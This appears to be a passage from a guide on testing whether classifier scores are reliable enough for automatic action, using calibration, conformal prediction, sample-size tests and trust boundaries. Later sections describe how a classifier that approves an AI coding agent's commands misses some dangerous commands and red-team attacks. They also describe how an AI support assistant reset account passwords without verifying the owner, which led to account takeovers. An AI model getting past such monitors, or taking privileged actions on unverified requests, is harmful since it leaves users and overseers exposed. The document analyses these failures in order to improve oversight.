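*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, when both errors are equally harmful and reviews are free, the best rule is to pass a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A classifier that is 60% sure should decide the case itself if the expert would be right 55% of the time, but even a classifier that is 95% sure should defer if the expert would be right 99% of the time.

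In a study of retinal photographs by Raghu and colleagues, doctors were less likely than the algorithm to make an error on only about 5% of the images. To find such images, the researchers trained two more networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's. Dividing the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone worked better than using only doctors or only the algorithm, and using the two networks worked better still. The networks also identified a group, 44% of the images, on which the algorithm made no errors, though it might still make errors on similar images from future patients. Part of the overall gain came from having more doctors look at each of the remaining images, rather than from assigning images to whoever was better at them.

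Training the classifier with the reviewer in mind can help too. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who identified five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images, their joint method got 70% right, compared with 62% for a method that trained the classifier separately, because the classifier didn't need to use limited data to learn images the expert could handle. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who was erratic with one group of people and less accurate overall than the classifier. The best combination of the two outperformed either alone, and sent the decision-maker more cases from the group they handled well.

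Almost all the experts in these two papers were simulated, and real ones are harder to learn from. Their accuracy changes with practice and fatigue, and staff leave and are replaced. The training data also has to include the experts' decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a system to choose among several experts normally requires an answer from every expert on every example. Its method matched the usual accuracy with less than 40% of those answers.

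A classifier can also be wrong when its score is extreme. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where targets and harmless cases look alike, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous case should get a middling score and fall into the review band. But a novel case, such as a reading from a broken sensor or a new kind of fraud, can get an extreme score that is meaningless, so the system needs a separate check for novel cases.

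### A test on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues compared several of these methods on a single task. Their classifier used weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River at The Dalles was warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. It was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. With costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review by a perfect reviewer, the results were:

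| Method | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Automatic, cutoff at 0.5 | About 2.6 |
| Two versions of learning to defer | 1.31 and 1.05 |
| Review every day | 1.00 |
| Automatic, cutoff based on costs | 0.60 |
| EcoTrust, the researchers' own system | 0.57 |
| Chow's rule | 0.42 |

Most of the improvement came from moving the automatic cutoff, which needs no reviewers. Chow's rule then cut the remaining cost by about 30%, with a person checking 31% of the days.

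EcoTrust estimated the risk of an error from six kinds of information, including how unusual the day's readings were. It ranked the risky days slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it cost more and sent 44% of days to review. To clear a day safely, it had to determine whether the risk was below 1%, and it had only about 100 past errors to learn from. It beat Chow's rule on six of 13 classifiers. The learning-to-defer methods were at a disadvantage because the classifier was kept fixed instead of being trained together with the deferral rule.

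The researchers also simulated reviewers who make mistakes. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, EcoTrust cost 1.56 per day even after adjusting for the reviewer's accuracy, compared with 0.60 for an automatic cutoff like the bank's with no reviewer. EcoTrust did worse because it automatically labels a day "warm" only when the probability is above 50%, so it can't raise the alarm at, say, 20% without asking someone. The full three-way rule would send this reviewer only the days with a probability between about 2.7% and 3.4%.

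At ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. EcoTrust's check for unfamiliar data correctly detected that the classifier was unreliable there, but it flagged every day for review, so the system automated nothing. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only because the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

### Putting every cost on one scale

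The three-way rule requires someone to declare that a missed fraud is as bad as 33 wrongly held payments. Many people would be reluctant to do this, especially when the harms include illness or the loss of a home.

Every cutoff implies a ratio between the cost of a false positive and the cost of a false negative, even if no one chose it, and stating the costs at least lets other people dispute them. In 1957 Chow proposed making as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate, which requires no stated costs but counts every error equally. Maximising the F1 score also implies a ratio. Muric and Minton note that the best cutoff for F1 is half the F1 score achieved. At an F1 of 0.93 the cutoff is 0.465, which would be right if a false positive cost 0.87 times as much as a false negative, a ratio that probably no one who uses F1 has deliberately chosen.

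The numbers can also be rough. Suppose the bank is confident only that a missed fraud costs between 50 and 200. With the 90% reviewer and a cost of 3 for a hold, the bank should review payments with a fraud probability between 2.9% and 22% if a missed fraud costs 50, and between 0.7% and 7.5% if it costs 200. Either way, it should clear payments below 0.7%, review those between 2.9% and 7.5%, and hold those above 22%. It needs a better estimate only for payments between 0.7% and 2.9% or between 7.5% and 22%.

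A more serious problem is that some harms are visible only across many cases. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of only 3 points. But when the system assigned each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right, the gap grew to 45 points. The system was set up to minimize only the number of errors, regardless of which group they affected.

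The three-way rule works one case at a time because the total cost is the sum of each case's cost, but a gap between two groups' error rates depends on all the cases together. Madras and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty for unfairness, varying its weight and plotting accuracy against fairness. Someone still has to choose a point on the curve, but they can see how much accuracy they would lose for each improvement in fairness.

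People may also mind an error more when software makes it. Raghu and colleagues account for this by weighting the algorithm's errors more heavily than the doctors'. Even with a very large weight, automation still has a role in their data, because the algorithm made no errors on many of the images.

An organisation might go further and decide that software must never close an account by itself. To apply that rule, the bank should remove automatic closure from the list of options and compare the other two, clearing the payment and sending it to a reviewer. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and a cost of 300 for a wrongful closure, it would then review every payment with more than a 26% chance of being fraud, including those the classifier is almost certain about. Giving a wrongful closure an enormous cost would not achieve this, because reviewers wrongly close accounts too. At a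 cost of 3,000, the bank would clear every payment with less than a 77% chance of being fraud, and as the cost rose further it would clear almost everything.

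## How to test whether a score is reliable enough to act on

The bank's rule for closing accounts lets the software act alone when the estimated probability of fraud is above 96%. This is safe only if payments with scores that high are fraudulent about as often as the scores imply. The bank can check this by comparing scores with known outcomes for past payments. The number of payments it has to check depends on how rare errors must be.

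### Stated and observed frequencies

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. In the definition that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses, a fraction *p* of the predictions made with confidence *p* are correct. The usual check is to group cases by score and count the targets in each group. For 100,000 payments, the results might look like this:

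| Score | Payments | Average stated chance of fraud | Observed share of frauds | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 90,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 1% to 26% | 7,000 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 26% to 96% | 2,500 | 50% | 49% | 1 |
| Above 96% | 500 | 98% | 80% | 18 |

Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its number of cases. Here it is very low, about 0.2 percentage points, because only one payment in 200 scores above 96%, so the large gap in that top group gets little weight. But the bank closes accounts automatically in that group, and it closed the accounts of 100 honest customers when it expected to close 10. If a wrongful closure costs 300, acting on these payments costs 60 each on average, while sending them to the 90% reviewer would cost 15.

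The bottom group has the same fault to a smaller degree. The gap is only 0.1 points, but it means the bank clears 270 frauds instead of the 180 that the scores predicted.

One remedy is to count high-confidence errors separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does this for guard models, which screen prompts to language models and the models' replies. Alongside the average calibration error, it reports the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate models compared, but it did substantially worse on both measures than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

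An average calibration error can also hide a difference between harmful and harmless items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten open models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Most of the models were small and are now old. Llama 3.1 8B had an average calibration error of 37 points, but its error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo 2 7B had an average error of only 13 points, one of the lowest among the general-purpose models. Someone choosing a moderator by average calibration might well have picked it, even though it missed 54% of the harmful items.

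All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on labelled cases, and converts it back. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9, which would lower a stated 99% to about 85% for the least overconfident model and 62% for the most. The scaling cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. But a single constant adjusts every score by the same formula, so it may not fix an error confined to the top group.

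### How errors fall as the system decides less

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases where its confidence is above a cutoff and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cutoff.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real risk-coverage curves with the best possible one. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of cases. If its confidence ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, it could decide 80% of the cases with no errors, and its risk would rise to 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, its risk would be 20% at any coverage. Real classifiers fall in between. Temperature scaling can't improve the curve,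 because it leaves the cases in the same order. A better order requires new information, for example from richer features or several models combined.

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ considerably in accuracy on the cases where they are most confident. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. On the half of the cases used for choosing cutoffs, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. On the half of those cases where each system was most confident, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time.

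That difference affects how many reviewers an organisation needs. The researchers wanted at least 76% of final verdicts to be right and assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Meeting that target on the other 375 cases, with allowance for chance, would have required human review of 39.2% of them for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. No clinician reviewed any cases, so these figures depend on the assumed 90%. Sonnet 5's cutoff would still have passed with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed reviewers who were right just over 80% of the time.

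Hu's moderator models varied in a similar way. When a person reviewed the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

A cutoff usually does better on the data used to choose it than on new data, because some of its apparent success is luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose cutoffs that just met a range of targets, and only 46% of them passed on new cases. When they aimed five points higher, 95% passed. Even meeting the target on new cases may not be enough. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% against a target of 76%, but with only 375 cases, its true score could easily have been as low as 72.5%, so the researchers did not pass it.

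### How many cases to check

Suppose the bank will let software act on a band of scores if at most 1% of the decisions are wrong. To check this, the bank picks cases at random from the band, has someone find out the truth about each, and counts the errors.

If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So if the bank checks 299 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. More precisely, a band with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in 20. If the bank wants to allow up to *k* errors, it needs enough cases that

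Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. This takes 473 cases with one error, or 628 with two.

The bank has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it checks 299 but would extend the check to 473 after finding one error, and pass the band if it found no more, a band with a 1% error rate would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Similarly, if the bank tests 20 cutoffs that are all just slightly too risky, it should expect about one to pass by luck. One solution is to start with the strictest cutoff, relax it step by step in an order chosen beforehand, and stop at the first failure.

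A band can also fail the test even when its true error rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 299 cases is only 22%. At 0.1% it is 74%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that with a limit of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, an 80% chance of passing takes 179 cases. If an organisation wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 groups, such as types of customer, it needs 450 cases in every group, because 50 tests have more chances of a wrong result. If the true error rate is 9%, the number rises to 13,407 per group.

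The researchers also calculated how much work several real systems could take on under such a test. With errors limited to 10%, a simple classifier for abusive comments could decide 97% of comments by itself. A language model that chose which software function to call could handle 17% of requests at that limit and 79% when the limit was 20%. Requiring a separate guarantee for each category reduced the shares at the 10% limit to 85% for the classifier and 9% for the language model.

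A 1% limit makes sense for closing accounts but is far too loose for clearing payments, since a program that cleared every payment would meet it if 1% of payments were fraudulent. The classifier in the first section's example had a false omission rate of about 0.05%. To show that the rate is below even 0.1%, someone would have to check 2,995 unmarked cases that the system would normally close unseen, and find no targets.

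### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of labels that probably includes the right one. For the bank, the set could be "fraud", "honest", both or neither. If the set has exactly one label the software can act on it, and otherwise the case goes to a person. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, describe the procedure, which works like this with a target of 90%:

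1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier, say 999 payments.
2. Give each one a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A fraud that the classifier thought had a 30% chance of being fraud scores 0.7.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1), the 900th, as the cutoff.
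4. For a new payment, calculate the score that each label would have if it were true, and include every label that scores at or below the cutoff.

If the new payment comes from the same source as the other 999, its true label's score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cutoff. This holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a poor classifier leaves more payments without exactly one label.

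The 90% is an average over all payments, so coverage of the rare class can be far lower. Out of 1,000 payments, about 10 are frauds, and the guarantee allows the set to omit the right label for 100. Those 100 could include all 10 frauds. This is quite likely, because honest payments fill most of the first 900 positions and so determine the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.05, the set includes "fraud" only when the classifier is at least 95% sure of it.

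The solution is to calculate one cutoff from frauds alone and another from honest payments alone, so that the 90% guarantee holds within each class. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on 15 datasets in which target cases were a minority, using seven kinds of classifier. On average, the set contained the right label for only 30.5% of target cases with a single cutoff, compared with 92.2% with separate cutoffs. On data about failures in lorries' air pressure systems, where 1.7% of cases were targets, separate cutoffs raised the figure from 0.8% to 89.8% for one family of classifiers.

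With separate cutoffs, the share of cases that did not get exactly one label, and so would go to a person, rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. The bank also needs at least nine labelled frauds for a target of 90% and at least 99 for a target of 99%. At a base rate of 1%, getting 99 frauds means labelling about 9,900 payments.

Even a guarantee for each class doesn't establish how often an automatic decision is right. If 100 of 10,000 payments are frauds, the guarantee allows the set to leave out "honest" for 990 of the 9,900 honest payments. If all 990 of those sets contained only "fraud", as did the sets for 90 real frauds, 92% of the accounts the software closed would belong to honest customers. So the bank should still use the binomial test on the cases it intends to act on.

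Conformal risk control also uses held-out data, but it limits an average loss instead of the chance of omitting the right label. The organisation defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, which must never rise as the cutoff becomes more cautious. The bank could set the loss to 1 when the software clears a fraud and 0 otherwise. At each cutoff, the bank adds up the losses on its held-out payments, adds 1 to allow for the worst possible loss on the next payment, and divides by the number of held-out payments plus one. It then picks the least cautious cutoff at which the result is within the limit. With 9,999 held-out payments and a limit of one cleared fraud per 1,000 payments, it can choose the least cautious cutoff at which the software cleared no more than nine frauds.

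This guarantee also holds only on average. If many banks followed the procedure, some of their cutoffs would exceed the limit. The binomial test is stricter because it limits the chance of accepting a cutoff that exceeds the limit. With the same 9,999 payments and a cutoff fixed beforehand, it would allow only four cleared frauds. Both methods, as used here, limit cleared frauds as a share of all payments. At a base rate of 1%, one cleared fraud per 1,000 payments is a tenth of all frauds. To limit the share of frauds that get through, the bank has to apply the method to frauds alone.

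### Confidence scores from language models

Many organisations now classify cases by asking a general-purpose language model a question, such as whether a post breaks a rule. The score can be the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", or a number the model gives when asked how confident it is. Hu found that the stated numbers were better calibrated for all six general-purpose models, but the word probabilities were better at ranking cases. Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better method can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. Many commercial models don't provide word probabilities, so the stated number is often the only option.

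When a model states its confidence as a number, it uses very few distinct values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on up to three sets of yes/no questions. The stated numbers mostly ranked cases well, but they allowed a median of only six cutoffs, and typically more than half of the cases shared the same value. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests because the extra digits were noise. Asking ten sub-questions and combining the answers raised the median to 228 cutoffs at ten times the cost. It improved the ranking in only four of 25 combinations of model and dataset.

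*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how coarse confidence scores can leave more cases for human review. Qwen3 32B judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Leaving 23.6% of the sentences undecided gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available cutoff, which left 39.7% undecided. A finer score, calculated from the model's probabilities for each digit of the stated number, reached 98% with 28.1% undecided.

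These scores are too coarse for a bank that clears payments below a 1% chance of fraud. The highest of the eight values was 98%, so the model could not express a risk below 2%. About two thirds of Sun and colleagues' questions had "yes" answers, so their results may not carry over to rare targets.

Newer models have the same problem. In the study of patients' records, the 16 systems used between five and 36 different confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and none of its cutoffs met the researchers' target on the first half of the data without sending every case to a person. Depending on the system, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 56% to 71% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Such scores can help decide which cases people should read first, but they are far too unreliable for automatic action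 with a 1% error limit, since even the best systems were wrong on about one in six of the verdicts in their most confident half.

Models trained for moderation may do somewhat better. The four in Hu's tests gave fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated on average, though ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items. Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of 12 tests. A test result therefore applies only to the model version and prompt tested, and an organisation that changes either should test again.

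### Wrong labels

All of these methods compare the classifier's decisions with labels that are assumed to be correct. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear to make about three errors in 299 cases and have only a 5% chance of passing the test with no errors.

Wrong labels can also make a bad classifier look good, which is more dangerous. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 2% of cases, and the person checking it sees its decisions, tends to agree with them, and misses four errors in five. The apparent error rate is then 0.4%, and the chance of passing rises from about 0.2% to 30%. A larger sample would not fix this. The bank needs more reliable labels, such as the results of full investigations, or at least a checker who doesn't know what the classifier decided.

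### When the data change

The tests also assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. A change in the base rate is the simplest way this assumption can fail, and it alters precision even if the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Conformal guarantees still hold after such a change if the cutoffs are set separately for each class, because each guarantee applies within its class, but they may not hold if one cutoff is used for all cases.

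Priye and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of requests sent to a virtual assistant. They had set the sorting system's cutoffs so that it would route at least 90% of the requests it handled correctly. When they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, accuracy on handled requests fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact change in proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system could then handle only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the change, the system handled 68.7% of requests and routed 86.7% of those correctly, still below the 90% target.

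Cases that look the same but now have different right answers are harder to handle, as when a platform forbids posts that it used to allow. The researchers simulated this by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. With 5% changed, new labels restored the accuracy, but the system could handle only about half of the requests. With 10% changed, no cutoff passed. When 2.5% of the answers had changed, monitoring that checked 5% of the traffic detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

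A classifier can remain confident when it is wrong about unfamiliar data, so a confidence cutoff may not send those errors to people for review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface. On the original data, their risk–coverage curves were on average 0.038 above the best possible curve. On altered data the gap grew to 0.187, because the models made many of the new errors with high confidence and a cutoff could not catch them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar problem when it took a model's most common answer to each question and averaged the confidence stated in the responses that gave that answer. The calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but calibration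 was still worse on the unfamiliar questions.

The confidence scores of the river classifier that Yu and colleagues tested were particularly unreliable. The classifier was wrong on at least a third of days at the ten other stations, but Chow's rule, which relies on the classifier's own confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days there to a reviewer.

No test on old data can rule out such a change, and someone who knows the cutoff may cause one deliberately. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds under any change requires either an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones or a system that can decline to decide. Such a system can use unlabelled new cases to find the ones unlike those it was tested on, but if everything has changed, it may have to decline to decide all of them.

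## Trust boundaries between a classifier and the system that acts on it

A test can show that a classifier's score is reliable enough for one purpose, but software makes it easy to use the same score for another. The program that freezes a bank account may receive only the label "fraud", without the probability or the conditions under which the classifier was tested.

### Where a guess becomes a fact

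In computer security, a trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises designers to mark these lines on a diagram, because data that crosses one may need checking before the system uses it. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that when a program stores checked and unchecked data together, programmers lose track of which is which and eventually use unchecked data.

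A program can make the same mistake with a classifier's labels. Suppose a customer's record contains a name, a date of birth and the entry "fraud: yes". Bank staff checked the name and date of birth against a passport, but the fraud entry is a classifier's guess. If the classifier is like the one in the first section's example, that guess would be wrong about two times in three. A program that closes every account with this entry treats the guess as a fact, which moves the trust boundary past the classifier. Anything that can influence the classifier, including messages and documents from strangers, can then cause an account to be closed.

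The bank can move the boundary back by storing each label with its score, the classifier version and the actions the bank has approved the label for. The program that closes accounts would then reject a label approved only for sorting a queue, without needing a person to check it. The program could also require separate evidence, such as a complaint from someone whose money has gone missing.

### What a test result covers

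In their study of patients' records, Chatrath and colleagues approved an AI system only for use with a specific cutoff and under an assumption about the reviewers. The same approach suits any classifier, because its reliability depends on the model, the population, the threshold and the action together. If a bank changes any of these, it needs to check again whether the software may act automatically. In the bank's own figures, a 20% chance of fraud was high enough to justify an automatic hold but far too low to justify an automatic closure.

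Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs commands on a user's computer and by default asks permission first. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high approval rates suggest that many people had stopped reading the requests, though they don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore added a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

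The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 from company employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In later tests, it missed 11% of dangerous commands in a study with paid testers and 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company. The classifier had changed by then, which accounts for some of the variation. Chance matters too, because with only 52 cases, the true miss rate behind the 17% figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

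Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had turned off permission requests, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reading every request carefully.

### A ranking used as a trigger

Suppose the bank scores each payment by multiplying its chance of fraud by its amount, so that investigators review the largest expected losses first. A £50,000 transfer with a 2% chance of fraud scores 1,000, and a £900 payment with a 90% chance scores 810. This order works well for the investigators, who look at the transfer, see that it is a house deposit and release it.

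A year later, another team wants a trigger for freezing accounts. It finds a column labelled "fraud risk score" and freezes every account with a payment scored above 900. The house buyer, who was 98% likely to be honest, can't complete the purchase, and the probable fraud goes through.

Reuse can go wrong even if the score measures only the chance of fraud, because a score can rank cases correctly without giving accurate probabilities. Suppose that 60% of payments scoring above 0.9 are really fraudulent. Investigators would find a queue with that much fraud very useful. But if wrongly closing an account costs 300 and missing a fraud costs 100, as in the earlier example, closing these accounts automatically costs 120 per case on average, compared with 60 for leaving them all open.

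### When people adapt

People have a reason to respond to a classifier only once it affects them. Suppose that half of the 950 fraudsters whom the classifier blocks in the running example switch to kinds of fraud it misses. It now catches 475 and misses 525, so recall falls from 95% to 47.5%. Precision falls from 32% to 19%, although the classifier treats any given payment as before. The number of marked payments drops from 2,930 to 2,455, and a manager who looked only at that figure might conclude that there was less fraud.

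People also adapt to human reviewers, but automatic action gives them faster and more consistent feedback. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, nevertheless argues that AI is well suited to areas where offenders keep changing their tactics. That could be true if the company updates its models faster than offenders adjust, but not if it sets a threshold and never changes it.

Updating a classifier can help it catch attacks that its developer has never seen. After Apollo Research reported weaknesses in the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set of attacks. According to Anthropic, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

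### Two checks with the same blind spot

The earlier calculation for two reviewers who must agree before the bank closes an account assumed that their mistakes were independent, but reviewers tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose that a tenth of cases are difficult, and each reviewer gets 82% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. Each is still right 90% of the time overall, but they agree on the wrong answer in 6.8% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent.

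Shared mistakes take away most of the benefit of the second reviewer. They raise the fraud probability above which a payment is worth reviewing from about 6%, when the reviewers' mistakes are independent, to 21%, which is not much better than the 26% for a single reviewer.

Anthropic's study with paid testers gives a real example. Each of 1,053 testers worked on a coding task, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published enough figures to work out how often the two agreed:

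| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that it wrongly allowed, but they refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the classifier's misses from 116 to 110.

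The comparison probably makes people look worse than they are in ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a person like them would add much as a second check only if the testers' results were very unrepresentative. A second check is more useful when it uses information that the first one lacks.

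### One classifier feeding another

The Claude Code classifier has two stages. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage checks only the actions the first stage flags, and it reduced that rate to 0.4%. But the second stage can only release flagged actions, so it can't catch harmful ones the first stage missed, and it raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

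That may be a good trade. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. It would be worth using if a missed dangerous action did less harm than about 780 false alarms. Anthropic's false alarms do little harm because the assistant usually finds another way to do the task.

The arrangement becomes riskier when different teams run the two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier at the bank receives the 2,930 payments that the first one marks, and freezes the accounts it classifies as fraudulent. If it detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly marks 10% of the honest payments, it freezes 855 fraudulent accounts and 198 honest ones. The first team then lowers its threshold to catch 980 frauds instead of 950, and passes on 4,950 honest payments instead of 1,980. The second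 classifier and its error rates are unchanged, but it now freezes 882 fraudulent accounts and 495 honest ones, more than doubling the number of innocent customers affected.

### When the classifier stops working

A system that depends on a classifier also needs a rule for when no score arrives. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, gives visits a score that helps site owners block automated programs. On 18 November 2025, a file that this classifier relied on doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, Cloudflare's newer servers returned error pages. The older ones kept running but gave visits a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block visits turned away legitimate visitors. A separate value for "unknown" would have let the sites distinguish a missing score from a very suspicious one.

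LANCOM Systems' product manual, *Action on error*, describes a web filter that can let users visit either every website or none when the server that rates websites is unreachable. By default, it blocks them all. This follows a long tradition in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that systems refuse access unless there is explicit permission. Someone wrongly refused access will usually complain, while someone wrongly given it may keep quiet. But Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* that this may not be enough for cars and planes, where refusing a command can be dangerous.

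Without a score, the bank knows only the base rate, so it must treat each payment as having a 1% chance of being fraud. With the same error costs as before, letting a payment through costs 1 unit on average, and holding it costs 2.97. The bank should therefore let payments through during a short failure, unless it expects the share of frauds to rise above 2.9%, which might well happen if fraudsters learn that the classifier is down.

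Another option is to keep using the last version that worked. Cloudflare now prefers this, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), which calls it "fail stale". Yesterday's fraud model is probably almost as good as today's, but yesterday's list of stolen cards may not be. Cloudflare also changed how it releases new settings, which used to reach all its servers within seconds without a trial on a small group first.

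### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could carry out some requests itself, including password resets. Users had long complained that they couldn't reach a person when they lost an account. Automation seemed to help, since Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada.

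That spring, outsiders used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. The affected accounts included that of a senior US Space Force official and Barack Obama's former White House account, according to Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026).

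Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) maintains that the tool worked properly and that a fault in separate code let it act without properly confirming that the request came from the account's owner. Even if so, the assistant could start a password reset on an unverified request, and many accounts had no other safeguard. A security executive quoted by Inside Retail described this as "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Human support staff relying on the same faulty check might have made the same mistake, though probably more slowly. Two-factor authentication did not depend on the faulty code, so accounts that used it still required a second proof of identity at login in addition to the new password.

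Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding password resets and required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. Isaac and Tan found that Meta paused one experiment but left its other AI support products running. Leaving them running was reasonable if the fault was confined to one place, but Meta was still reviewing the other systems at the time.

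### Giving software authority in stages

An organisation can reduce these risks by gradually giving software the power to act. It can start with a silent trial, which records what the classifier would have done while people decide every case without seeing its output. In the earlier example, 500 of every 100,000 payments scored above 96%, so the bank would need about 60,000 payments to get the 299 high-scoring payments needed to test for a 1% error rate. It would have to wait longer to learn which were frauds, and longer still to include paydays and holidays. The bank also can't learn from a silent trial how fraudsters will adapt, since the classifier isn't blocking them yet.

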